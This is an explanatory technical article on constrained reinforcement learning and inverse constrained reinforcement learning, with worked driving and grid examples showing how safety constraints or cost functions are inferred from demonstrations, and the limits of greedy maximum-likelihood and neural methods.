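# Learning safety cost functions from a baseline policy, and when constrained reinforcement learning can skip that step

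## A policy to learn from and a constraint to obey

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) to earn more. Safe reinforcement learning adds a constraint that the policy must obey. Often there is also an existing policy to learn from, such as a human driver or an older controller. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraint-mismatched Baseline Policies* (Yang, Rosca and colleagues, 2021) includes a small driving task with both a constraint and a policy to learn from. The agent sees the screen of a car-racing game and chooses steering, gas and brake. It earns points for each tile of track it visits, loses one point per time step, and may brake at most five times, which encourages a smooth ride. A human player recorded 20 minutes of driving after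 being told to stay in the lane, but was not told about the braking rule.

The trainer could infer from the recordings a cost function that the driver seems to respect, then train the agent against it. Alternatively, the trainer could take the braking rule as given and use the recordings only as a guide to driving. Inference looks like wasted effort in this task, since the rule is already written down and the driver was not following it. But if nobody had written the rule down, and the recordings came from a chauffeur who knew from long practice when braking upsets passengers, the recordings would be the only evidence of the rule.

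### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, probabilities for moving from one state to the next, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a cost function $C(s,a)$. In the racing game the cost counts uses of the brake. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. Each policy $\pi$ then has an expected discounted reward and an expected discounted cost:

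$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest $J_R$ among those for which $J_C(\pi)\le h_C$, where $h_C$ is the cost limit.

In a two-state example, a car is either on a straight or at a bend. At every step, including the first, each state has probability one half, whatever the car did before. On a straight, the car earns 1 at no cost. At a bend, it can coast through, which also earns 1 at no cost, or arrive fast and brake, which earns 3 at a cost of 1. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on add up to 10, so the car spends on average 5 discounted steps on straights and 5 at bends. Braking at every bend gives $J_R = 5\cdot 1+5\cdot 3=20$ and $J_C=5$, while never braking gives $J_R=10$ and $J_C=0$.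 With a cost limit of 2, the best policy brakes at 40% of bends, for a cost of $5\times 0.4=2$ and a reward of 14.

It often helps to describe a policy by how often it visits each state and action. The occupancy measure does this:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

For the policy that brakes at 40% of bends, the shares are 0.5 for driving on a straight, 0.2 for braking at a bend and 0.3 for coasting through one. The expected cost is the sum of each share times its cost, multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$, which here gives $10\times 0.2\times 1=2$. Expected reward is calculated the same way, so both totals are linear in the occupancy measure, and a small CMDP with known transition probabilities can be solved as a linear program. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits this result to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on CMDPs and adds the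 corollary that, with $K$ constraints, an optimal policy mixes at most $K+1$ deterministic ones. The car has one constraint, and its best policy mixes two deterministic policies, always braking and never braking.

Linearity also implies that if every policy that maximises reward without regard to cost breaks the limit, then the best policy within the limit uses it up exactly. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this by taking a policy that leaves part of its limit unused and mixing in a little of the unconstrained optimum. Reward rises, and if the added share is small enough, the cost stays within the limit, so the original policy was not the best one. This matters for inference because the behaviour of an agent that truly maximises reward within its limit is evidence of where that limit lies.

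### Turning the constraint into a price

Most practical algorithms replace the constraint with a penalty, giving the agent the reward $R-\lambda C$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ is the penalty per unit of cost. This works because the value of a weighted sum of reward and cost is the weighted sum of their values when both share a discount factor, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Altman proved in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that, under appropriate conditions, the linear program and its dual, in which the multipliers are the unknowns, have the same optimal value.

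In the example, the right penalty is 2 per unit of cost. Braking then earns $3-2=1$, the same as coasting, so either choice is optimal. With a lower penalty the car brakes at every bend, and with a higher one it never brakes. The penalty also equals the reward gained by loosening the limit by one unit, since raising $h_C$ from 2 to 3 increases the best attainable reward from 14 to 16.

Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance, so the usual method, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes, updates it during training according to the policy's violations. In the example, a multiplier that starts at 1 produces a car that always brakes and breaks the limit. The multiplier then climbs past 2, the car stops braking altogether, and the multiplier falls again. These swings are also a problem in practice. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning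 Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, ran into oscillation with Lagrangian methods and chose a different penalty scheme.

### Hard and soft constraints, and two things called a "constraint set"

The condition $J_C\le h_C$ limits an average, so it is weaker than a rule against using the brakes more than five times on any lap. Gaurav and colleagues illustrate the difference with the instruction to use no more than 3 units of energy. A hard constraint applies this limit to each trajectory (one complete run of states and actions), while a soft constraint applies it to the average across trajectories, so some runs may use 4 units if the average is at most 3.

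The car that brakes at 40% of bends satisfies a soft limit of 2 but violates a hard one, because it has a probability of $0.2^3=0.008$ of braking on each of its first three steps, which already gives a discounted cost of $1+0.9+0.81=2.71$.

If costs are never negative, limiting the average cost to 0 is equivalent to requiring that every trajectory have zero cost, except with probability zero. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define a hard constraint in nearly this way, as one whose limit equals the smallest cost that any trajectory can have. A small positive limit still bounds the probability of a violation. Wachi and colleagues note that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so holding the expected, undiscounted count to 0.01 keeps at least 99% of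 trajectories entirely clear of them. When the environment is random, this may be the strongest guarantee available, since the probability of a violation rarely drops to zero.

The literature uses the term "constraint set" for two different objects. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) use it for a set of state-action pairs that violate some specification, and *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same definition. Yang and colleagues use it for the set of policies whose expected cost stays within the limit. Only the first meaning refers to things the agent must avoid, so a reader who moves between these papers can easily read a sentence as its opposite. The clearer names are *forbidden set* for the state-action pairs and *constraint set* for the policies. If the rule for the car were "never brake at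 a bend", the forbidden set would contain only the pair (bend, brake). With a soft limit of 2, no pair is forbidden, and the constraint set contains every policy whose expected discounted cost is at most 2.

### Baseline policies and expert policies

A baseline policy is any existing policy that the learner can consult. It may be bad at the task and may break the constraint. The policy that Yang and colleagues trained on the human recordings had a discounted reward of only about 5, and they call it highly sub-optimal. An expert policy, by contrast, must be near-optimal for a known reward while obeying the constraint that the learner does not know.

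To use a baseline as a guide, an algorithm needs a measure of how far the learner has moved from it. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which in state $s$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_B(s)\big)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_B(a|s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies choose alike and grows as they differ more. Suppose the human baseline $\pi_B$ brakes at 80% of bends and the learner $\pi$ at 40%. The divergence is then $0.4\ln(0.4/0.8)+0.6\ln(0.6/0.2)\approx 0.38$ at a bend and 0 on a straight. Summed over the 5 discounted steps at bends, it is about 1.9, which Yang and colleagues write as $J_D(\pi)$. The measure is not symmetric, and it becomes infinite if the learner ever takes an action that the baseline never takes. The formula does not require the baseline to be good or safe. In the example, the baseline incurs a cost of 4 against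 a limit of 2, and the divergence from it is still well defined.

Constraint inference requires much more of the demonstrator. Its basic reasoning, which Scobee and Sastry attribute to earlier work by Glen Chou and colleagues, is that if the demonstrator could have earned more reward by going somewhere but did not go there, a constraint must have prevented it. This follows only if the demonstrator wanted the reward and was able to get it.

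Two drivers in the two-state world show how this reasoning can go wrong. The first never brakes at bends and so gives up 2 points every time. If she is an expert, the learner can infer that braking is forbidden. If she is only a baseline, she may be slow, or may not have noticed that late braking earns points, and the learner has inferred a rule that does not exist. The second driver brakes at 80% of bends. If he is an expert, then no state-action pair is forbidden, and the limit must be 4, because a constrained optimum uses its limit exactly. If the true limit is 2 and he was ignoring it, an agent trained on that inference will brake twice as much as it should. The inferred constraint can therefore be too strict or too loose, and the recordings alone do not show whether a driver is an expert. The player in the racing game was told to stay in the lane and did not know about the braking rule,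 so the recordings could at best contain evidence of the lane rule.

*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) distinguishes demonstrators who are noisy or inconsistent from those who do as well as their equipment allows, for instance with a joystick that forces them to switch modes. Even though the second kind of demonstrator is competent, a constraint inferred from their behavior may reflect the joystick's limits rather than a safety requirement.

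It is still standard to assume that the demonstrator is an expert. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses optimal demonstrations that obey the constraints and, in its main setting, a known reward. The reward is known because, as Gaurav and colleagues note, it is difficult to tell from behaviour alone whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximising a reward, or both. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) objects that real demonstrators differ in what they want. Its method groups trajectories and learns separate reward weights for each group, along with constraints that all groups share.

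### What "learning a cost function from a baseline policy" can mean

Yang and colleagues say one advantage of SPACE, their algorithm for combining a baseline policy with a known constraint, is that it avoids "the computational burden of learning a cost function for the baseline policy". That phrase can be read in at least three ways, which require different data and methods.

Learning from a demonstrator's policy can mean inferring the constraint that the demonstrator obeyed. This is called inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), and a new agent can use the inferred constraint as a safety limit during training.

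It can also mean inferring the objective that explains the demonstrator's behaviour. Control theorists call the quantity to minimise a "cost", so their cost function is often just a reward function with the sign reversed. The work that Yang and colleagues cite for the burden, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020), does this. The researchers asked 30 people whether they would accelerate or stop at a yellow light, given a $500 ticket for running a red and a fine for returning a rental car late. Most preferred to stop, even when the light turned red only 5% of the time and stopping was the worse choice on average. The researchers explained this with a model that has no safety constraint, in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. A constraint-learning algorithm that treated these drivers as experts might well have inferred a ban on driving through yellow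 lights.

The difference between an objective and a constraint shows up when the task changes. Liu and colleagues give an example in which the shortest route earns 10 and passes through a certain state, while a second route avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the second route. Forbidding the state explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5 for entering it, since $10-1.5=8.5$ is less than 9. If the second route earned only 8, an agent with the constraint would still avoid the state, but an agent with the penalty would enter it because 8.5 is more than 8.

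On the remaining reading, "learning the cost" means estimating a single number, $J_C(\pi_B)$, the cost that the baseline's behaviour would incur in the new task. When the cost function is known and the task has not changed, this only requires counting the brake presses in the recordings. It becomes a prediction problem when the new task differs from the old one. Yang and colleagues list *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) among the works that assess demonstration data in a similar way, although the confidence scores in that paper rate a demonstration's quality, not its cost under a safety rule.

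ICRL grew out of inverse optimal control, the problem of finding the function that a given controller optimises, which Rudolf Kalman posed in 1964. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell applied the idea to Markov decision processes in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In the late 2010s, researchers including Chou and colleagues and Scobee and Sastry held the reward fixed and inferred the constraints instead.

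### What the practitioner has in hand

Whether this inference is necessary depends on what the practitioner knows about the cost. In the racing game, the cost function and the limit are both specified, so the agent can compute its cost at every step and constrained reinforcement learning applies directly. The baseline policy is an optional aid, and training under the known constraint can correct its faults.

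Sometimes people can observe costs without having a formula for them, as when a passenger presses a button because the ride feels rough or a sensor measures strain on a joint. The agent receives a number after each step, so it can average those numbers to estimate $J_C$, or fit a function to them by ordinary regression, without modeling why a demonstrator acted as they did. Someone must still choose the limit, and the agent must incur some costs to observe them, which may be intolerable when a cost is a collision.

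The hardest case is having only behaviour to learn from. Liu and colleagues give the example of merging onto a highway, where the safe distance between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. Experienced drivers keep that distance without being able to state the rule, and no instrument measures a cost when a gap is slightly too small. If those drivers are close enough to expert, recordings of their driving contain information about the rule that isn't available anywhere else.

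## Inferring forbidden states and actions by maximum likelihood

The simplest case of learning a rule from demonstrations alone is a small world with a known reward and a hard constraint, where the learner only has to infer which states and actions are forbidden. Scobee and Sastry choose the forbidden set that makes the demonstrations most likely. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* starts from the same likelihood but replaces the list of forbidden state-action pairs with a neural network.

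### The nominal model and the likelihood

The procedure begins with a nominal model, which has the task's states, actions, transitions and reward but not the unknown constraint. The model can be deliberately too permissive. Scobee and Sastry's example is a generic car model with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². Inference narrows it to a particular car on a particular road, where the legal speed limit is 100 km/h and the engine can accelerate the car at no more than 4 m/s². Someone who wants only the safety rules must separate them from the physical limits afterwards. A nominal model can also describe a system as it was when engineers understood it well, in which case the inferred constraints show what has changed since.

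The learner also needs an assumption about how demonstrators choose. Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model that Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, in which demonstrators favour trajectories with high reward but sometimes take worse ones. In a deterministic environment, a trajectory $\xi$ that avoids the forbidden set $F$ has probability

$$P_F(\xi)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\xi)}}{Z(F)},\qquad Z(F)=\sum_{\xi'\text{ avoiding }F}e^{\beta R(\xi')},$$

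and a trajectory that enters $F$ has probability zero. The number $\beta$ describes how reliably the demonstrator pursues reward. At $\beta=0$ the choices are random, and as $\beta$ grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. Scobee and Sastry fold $\beta$ into the reward, which amounts to setting it to 1.

Suppose a driver can reach a town by a bridge, a ring road or a hill road, with total rewards of −2, −3 and −4. The exponentials of these rewards are 0.135, 0.050 and 0.018, so the nominal model predicts the bridge 66.5% of the time, the ring road 24.5% and the hill road 9.0%. In every demonstration, however, the driver takes the ring road.

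The probability of $N$ independent demonstrations is the product of their exponentiated rewards divided by $Z(F)^N$. The rewards do not depend on $F$, so the demonstrations become more likely only if $Z(F)$ shrinks without $F$ forbidding anything a demonstrator did. Removing trajectories shrinks $Z(F)$, and removing those most probable under the nominal model shrinks it most. The maximum-likelihood forbidden set therefore removes the most probability mass without ruling out any demonstration. If all forbidden sets were equally plausible beforehand, it is also the most probable set given the demonstrations.

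Forbidding the bridge removes 66.5% of the probability mass and raises the ring road's probability to 73.1%. Forbidding the hill road removes only 9.0%. The method therefore ranks possible rules by how attractive the forbidden route was, since the absence of a more attractive route from the recordings is stronger evidence of a rule against it.

### Too many possible constraints

If the learner may forbid any combination of state-action pairs, the likelihood is highest when it forbids every pair outside the recordings, because forbidding a pair that no demonstrator used can only reduce $Z(F)$. This solution is useless because an agent trained under it could do only what the demonstrators had already done, and might have no legal action if it started from a new place.

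Scobee and Sastry consider three remedies. Domain experts can supply a short list of plausible constraints. The learner can subtract a penalty for the size of the forbidden set, which Liu and colleagues write as maximising $\log P(\text{removed trajectories})-\alpha|F|$, where a larger $\alpha$ favours smaller sets. But the number of combinations to search grows exponentially with the number of states, actions and features. Scobee and Sastry therefore build the set one piece at a time, and each piece forbids a single state, a single action in every state, or a single feature, such as driving on grass.

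The learner scores a piece using the share of trajectories that touch it at least once. Ziebart's algorithm computes the expected number of visits, so a trajectory that stays in a cell for five steps would count five times. Scobee and Sastry modified it to count each trajectory only once. This puts states, actions and features on the same scale, so the learner can compare "never enter this cell" directly with "never move diagonally".

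Choosing the best combination of pieces is still hard, because one trajectory may touch several of them and its probability should count only once. This is the maximum-coverage problem of picking a fixed number of sets that together cover as much weight as possible. It is NP-hard, so an exact method that is fast on every large instance is very unlikely to exist. The greedy algorithm finds an approximate solution. It starts with an empty forbidden set and repeatedly adds the piece that removes the most remaining probability without excluding a demonstration, recalculating the probabilities after each addition.

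The greedy choice can go wrong when the same trajectories pass through more than one cell. Suppose that 39% of expected trajectories pass through cell A and another 39% through cell B. A third cell, X, is on 40% of trajectories, half of which also pass through A and the other half through B. The algorithm takes X first. Adding A then removes another 19%, for a total of 59%, whereas choosing A and B would have removed 78%.

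Scobee and Sastry prove that the damage has a limit. After $i$ steps, the greedy set removes at least

$$1-\Big(\frac{i-1}{i}\Big)^i$$

of the mass that the best combination of $i$ pieces would remove. The fraction is 1 after one step, 0.75 after two and 0.70 after three, and it falls towards 0.63. The cells A, B and X come close to the worst case for two steps, since 59/78 is about 0.76. The guarantee concerns only how much probability the algorithm removes. If X is a perfectly legal cell that nobody happened to enter, the algorithm has still met its bound.

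### When to stop

The algorithm also needs a rule for when to stop adding pieces. Scobee and Sastry measure the KL divergence from the observed distribution of trajectories to the predicted one, and the algorithm stops when the next piece would reduce this divergence by no more than a chosen threshold. A threshold on the likelihood of the whole data set would not work well, because that likelihood depends on the number of demonstrations. If each demonstration has probability 0.731, two together have probability 0.53 and ten have 0.04, though the model fits them equally well.

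In the example, the observed distribution assigns probability 1 to the ring road, so the divergence is the negative logarithm of the ring road's predicted probability.

| | Nothing forbidden | Bridge forbidden | Bridge and hill road forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge (reward −2) | 0.665 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring road (reward −3) | 0.245 | 0.731 | 1 |
| Hill road (reward −4) | 0.090 | 0.269 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 1.41 | 0.31 | 0 |

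Forbidding the bridge cuts the divergence by 1.09. With a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm then forbids the hill road too, which cuts the divergence by another 0.31. The fit is now perfect, but the evidence for the second inference is much weaker than for the first. If the bridge is closed and the hill road is open, a driver still skips the hill road 73.1% of the time, so two demonstrations would both miss it 53% of the time, and ten would all miss it 4% of the time. The stopping rule does not account for the number of demonstrations, so it forbids the hill road after two just as it would after ten.

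Adding a new piece reduces the divergence by $-\ln(1-m)$, where $m$ is the share of currently expected trajectories that the piece would remove. With a threshold of 0.1, the learner therefore accepts any piece that removes more than 9.5% of the trajectories it currently expects. The number of demonstrations affects only which pieces remain eligible.

The order of inference also matters. The hill road starts with 9.0% of the mass, just too little to forbid, and passes the threshold only because removing the bridge raises its share to 26.9%. The result also depends on how reliable the drivers are assumed to be. With $\beta=3$ instead of 1, a driver who cannot use the bridge would take the hill road less than 5% of the time, and the rule would not forbid it. Anyone using the method is therefore judging the demonstrators' competence, even if only through the scale of the reward.

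A Bayesian learner would account for the number of demonstrations. Suppose it has already ruled out the bridge and starts with even odds that the hill road is closed. After two demonstrations on the ring road, it would put the chance of closure at 65%, and after ten, at 96%. Liu and colleagues describe a method by Dimitris Papadimitriou and colleagues that keeps a probability distribution over forbidden sets, but note that it works mainly in discrete state spaces. Another response is to seek better demonstrations. The algorithm in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses start and goal states for the next demonstration to reduce uncertainty about the constraint. Here, that would mean asking a driver to start where the hill road is the best choice.

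### What the experiments found

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid in which an agent travels from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving up, down, sideways or diagonally, and loses reward for the distance it travels. Some cells produce a "green" or "blue" feature. With 100 simulated demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm correctly selected a feature constraint, then an action constraint, then a state constraint.

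It missed others, including a ban on the diagonal move up and to the left, which takes the agent away from its goal. An unconstrained agent would hardly ever make that move, so its absence from the demonstrations gave the learner almost no evidence of the ban. The omission does no harm while the goal stays in the bottom-right corner. But if an engineer reused the inferred constraints for an agent heading to the top-left, the forbidden move would be one of the agent's most useful, and the inferred constraints would allow it.

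Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging over 10 independent draws. They defined the false positive rate as the share of selected constraints that were not real. Lower thresholds produced more false positives, and more demonstrations produced fewer. With fewer than 10 demonstrations and a very low threshold, the KL divergence could be very small even though the false positive rate was high. The same problem appears in the example, where assuming the hill road is closed gives a perfect fit even if the road is open. When there are few demonstrations, a close match to them is therefore poor evidence that the inferred constraints are right.

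To test the algorithm on human data, the researchers recorded people walking across an empty floor and used those walks to learn a reward for short paths. They then added an obstacle, recorded 16 volunteers walking around it, and divided the floor into one-foot squares. The algorithm detected an obstacle in the middle. It missed some of the squares the obstacle covered, though the squares it marked made the missed ones unlikely to be visited, and it wrongly marked three free squares. Lowering the threshold to recover the missed squares could have caused it to mark more free ones. The result is encouraging for human data, but the case was easy because the reward came from walks over the same floor and people are unlikely to walk through an obstacle by mistake.

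A later version of the greedy search, in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, shows the same errors. The paper's simulated walkers prefer either grass or rocks and must avoid water. On a 6-by-6 grid with 20 trajectories, the algorithm marked the water as forbidden, but also several harmless cells that no walker had visited. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, it found on average 95.5% of the forbidden cells, and about 13% of the cells it marked were harmless. The paper reports a false positive rate of 2.1% for these runs, which fits the more usual definition, the share of harmless cells that the algorithm marks, and so is not comparable with Scobee and Sastry's figure.

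The same paper gives 0.01 to 2 as the usual range for the threshold. By the formula above, a piece must remove at least 1% of the expected trajectories at a threshold of 0.01 and 86% at a threshold of 2. A threshold of 2 gave the fewest false positives in the paper's tests, but on the three roads it would leave even the bridge open, an error that the false positive rate does not count.

### Demonstrators who break the rule or want something else

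Scobee and Sastry require every demonstration to respect every constraint the learner is meant to find. If even one driver in a hundred crosses the closed bridge, the algorithm can no longer forbid the bridge. The hill road then keeps its original 9.0% share, which is below the threshold, so the algorithm infers no constraints, even though the other 99 drivers avoided the most attractive route.

One alternative is to give each candidate constraint a probability. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) does this with MESC-IRL, which can also learn soft constraints. When it accepted only constraints with a probability of at least 0.6, MESC-IRL did better than Scobee and Sastry's algorithm on false positives and KL divergence with few demonstrations, and about equally well with more. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*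 (2022) tested the method on random grids where breaking a constraint carried a 50-point penalty. False positives fell sharply as the number of demonstrations grew, and at the best probability cutoff the method almost never added a nonexistent constraint, even with few demonstrations.

A mistaken reward also causes errors, because it changes which missing routes seem surprising. If drivers dislike bridges and the assumed reward omits this, the model overestimates how often they would cross the bridge and wrongly infers that it is closed. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* compared its method, which learns reward weights, with an earlier maximum-likelihood method that takes the reward as given. On a 5-by-5 grid, the mean squared error of the inferred constraints was 0.027 for the new method and 0.25 for the earlier one. Separating walkers into two groups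 by preference, which the paper presents as a main advantage, lowered the error only from 0.027 to 0.023 in another test. Most of the improvement over the earlier method therefore probably comes from something other than the grouping, perhaps from learning the reward.

### When outcomes are random

The likelihood above is exact only when each action has one certain outcome. Suppose a driver can take a main road with reward −2 or a forest track that leads at random to one of four villages, with a total reward of −5 in each case. The original formula counts one trajectory on the main road and four on the track, each of the four with weight $e^{-5}$, and predicts that drivers take the track 17% of the time. But the driver chooses only between the road and the track, whose expected rewards are −2 and −5. A model that compares these expected rewards predicts that drivers take the track 4.7% of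 the time. If no demonstrator takes the track, forbidding it reduces the KL divergence by 0.18 in the first model and 0.05 in the second. At a threshold of 0.1, the original formula would lead the learner to forbid the track, even though drivers avoid it only because its expected reward is lower.

The correction is to use causal entropy. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it as the sum, over time steps, of the randomness in the agent's action given the current state, with later steps discounted. The ordinary entropy of a trajectory also includes the randomness of the environment's transitions. Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that maximising ordinary entropy creates a bias towards actions with uncertain and possibly dangerous outcomes.

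McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, rebuilt the greedy method on this basis. Working back from the last time step, they calculate

$$Q_F(s,a)=R(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_F(s')\big],\qquad V_F(s)=\ln\!\!\sum_{a\text{ allowed}}\!\!e^{Q_F(s,a)},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An allowed action then has probability $e^{Q_F(s,a)-V_F(s)}$. The expectation averages over outcomes, so four villages no longer count as four choices. Each new constraint removes terms from the sum and lowers the value $V_F$ of the starting state, and the constraint that lowers it most makes the demonstrations most likely. In a deterministic world $e^{V_F}$ at the start is just $Z(F)$, so the rule is the same as before.

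Randomness also means that a hard constraint can't always guarantee safety, since even a careful driver may skid onto the verge. McPherson and colleagues instead limit the probability that any chosen action leads to a dangerous state. A limit of 0 bans every action that might lead there, and a limit of 1 bans nothing. Lowering the limit never makes the demonstrations less likely unless it rules out one of them, so the algorithm picks the lowest limit that allows them all. If the riskiest action in the recordings had a 10% chance of a skid, the inferred limit is 10%, provided that every state leading to the verge still has a legal action. This method estimates the demonstrators' tolerance for risk along with the constraint, but a single reckless choice can raise the estimate.

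They tested the method on a grid with moves in eight directions, where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random other direction. Given 100 simulated demonstrations, the method selected five real constraints first. The sixth was false and lay on the edge of the area the demonstrators had visited, while real constraints farther out remained undetected. The likelihood gains had dropped off after the fourth constraint, so a strict stopping rule might have missed the fifth, and a lenient one would have admitted the sixth. Every risk limit in the test was 0.25, so the results provide little evidence on how well the method estimates risk tolerance.

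Baert and colleagues measured the effect of randomness more directly, on a grid where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring cell instead of taking its chosen action. As these random moves became more frequent, their causal-entropy method lost a little reward and committed slightly more violations. Two methods based on ordinary entropy worked when randomness was low but failed at higher levels. This pattern matches the theory, although the methods differ in other ways, so the type of entropy may not explain the whole gap.

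The causal-entropy algorithm of McPherson and colleagues still has to score every possible constraint, and it needs explicit transition probabilities. Baert and colleagues consider these requirements impractical even for large discrete worlds. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference on Continuous State Spaces* avoids part of the difficulty by training a policy with deep reinforcement learning and sampling trajectories from it to estimate how often an unconstrained agent would violate each candidate constraint. Baert and colleagues instead learn a cost function from simulated experience, without a list of candidates, though they still assume that the demonstrations are near-optimal and free of violations.

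## Learning a cost function by alternating with a constrained learner

The greedy method must test possible constraints one by one, which is impractical for a simulated four-legged robot with 113 continuous state variables. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* keeps the same likelihood but estimates it from samples. It trains a neural network to predict which states and actions are allowed, trains a policy under the network's current predictions, and compares that policy's trajectories with the demonstrations.

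### The gradient and the loop

The network gives each state-action pair a score $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ between 0 and 1, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. A score near 1 means that the pair is probably allowed. The score of a trajectory is the product of the scores of its steps, so one clearly forbidden step brings it close to zero. With $N$ demonstrations $\xi_i$, the average log-likelihood is

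$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\beta R(\xi_i)+\ln\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)\big]-\ln\sum_{\xi}e^{\beta R(\xi)}\zeta_\theta(\xi).$$

The last term runs over all trajectories, so nobody can compute it for a robot. Its gradient is easier, because it equals an average over the trajectories that a maximum-entropy agent would produce under the current scores:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta_\theta(\xi_i)-\mathbb E_{\xi\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta_\theta(\xi)\big].$$

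Each update therefore raises scores where the demonstrators go and lowers them where the current policy goes, and the two terms cancel where both go equally often.

Suppose the bridge, ring road and hill road each have one adjustable parameter, which a sigmoid converts to a score, and every score starts at 0.5. The current policy takes the three roads 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the time, while the demonstrators always take the ring road. The gradients are then −0.33 for the bridge, +0.38 for the ring road and −0.045 for the hill road. The bridge's parameter falls about seven times as fast as the hill road's, so the roads rank in the same order as under the greedy method.

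The forward step trains the policy with $1-\zeta_\theta$ as the cost, using a Lagrange multiplier. Although the aim is to learn a hard constraint, this step uses a soft one with a very small limit. The scores never quite reach 1, so every policy has some cost and none could meet a limit of exactly 0. The whole procedure is:

```
given: demonstrations D, a simulator with the known reward, a small limit
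start with a random constraint network and a random policy

repeat N times:
    FORWARD STEP
    train the policy to maximise reward,
        keeping its expected cost (1 - score) within the limit
    old network <- current network

    CONSTRAINT UPDATE
    repeat up to B times:
        sample trajectories S from the policy
        weight each pair in S by (current score / old score)
        gradient <- average log-gradient on D
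                    - weighted average log-gradient on S
                    + gradient of the regulariser
        move the network's weights along the gradient
        stop if the implied policy has moved too far from the old one

return the constraint network and the policy
```

### Reusing trajectories between updates

Training a policy takes much longer than updating the constraint network, so the researchers made up to ten constraint updates after each forward step. The sampled trajectories then come from a policy trained under an older version of the network. Importance sampling corrects for this mismatch with the weight $\omega(s,a)=\zeta_\theta(s,a)/\zeta_{\bar\theta}(s,a)$, where $\bar\theta$ denotes the older parameters. If a state-action pair's score has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, the pair counts half as much. Using a separate weight for each step is an approximation that assumes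 the sum over all trajectories has barely changed.

Small changes in the scores compound over a long trajectory. If every score falls by 1%, the combined weight of a 1,000-step trajectory falls to 0.00004. The method therefore estimates the KL divergence between the old policy and the one the new network implies, in both directions, and stops updating the network when either estimate passes a threshold.

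One of this check's two formulas is wrong. The paper bounds the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one by $2\ln\bar\omega$, where $\bar\omega$ is the average trajectory weight. If an update lowers every score, $\bar\omega$ is below 1 and the bound is negative, but a KL divergence is never negative. An implementation can instead estimate the exact value, $\ln\bar\omega-\mathbb E[\ln\omega]$, from the same samples. The other formula, for the divergence from the new policy to the old one, is valid.

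The researchers switched off importance sampling, early stopping, or both on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and varied the number of updates per round. They ran each setting with five random seeds and concluded that both techniques are important to the method's success.

### Robots, rewards and transfer

In one of the main tasks, an agent on a track earns 3 points each time it moves onto a tile with a dollar sign. The designers wanted it to drive clockwise, but an unconstrained agent earns more by stepping back and forth onto one tile. The learner received a single demonstration of 200 steps. In the other two tasks, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant earn reward for distance in any direction. Running backwards is easier for both, so the hidden constraint forbade positions below −3. The learner received 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant.

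The researchers measured the average number of violations per time step and the reward collected in a version of the task where the first violation ends the episode. On both measures, the learned constraints let new agents match the expert, and so did a variant of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a method that trains a policy to be indistinguishable from the demonstrator. An ordinary classifier trained to separate demonstrations from the unconstrained agent's trajectories did much worse.

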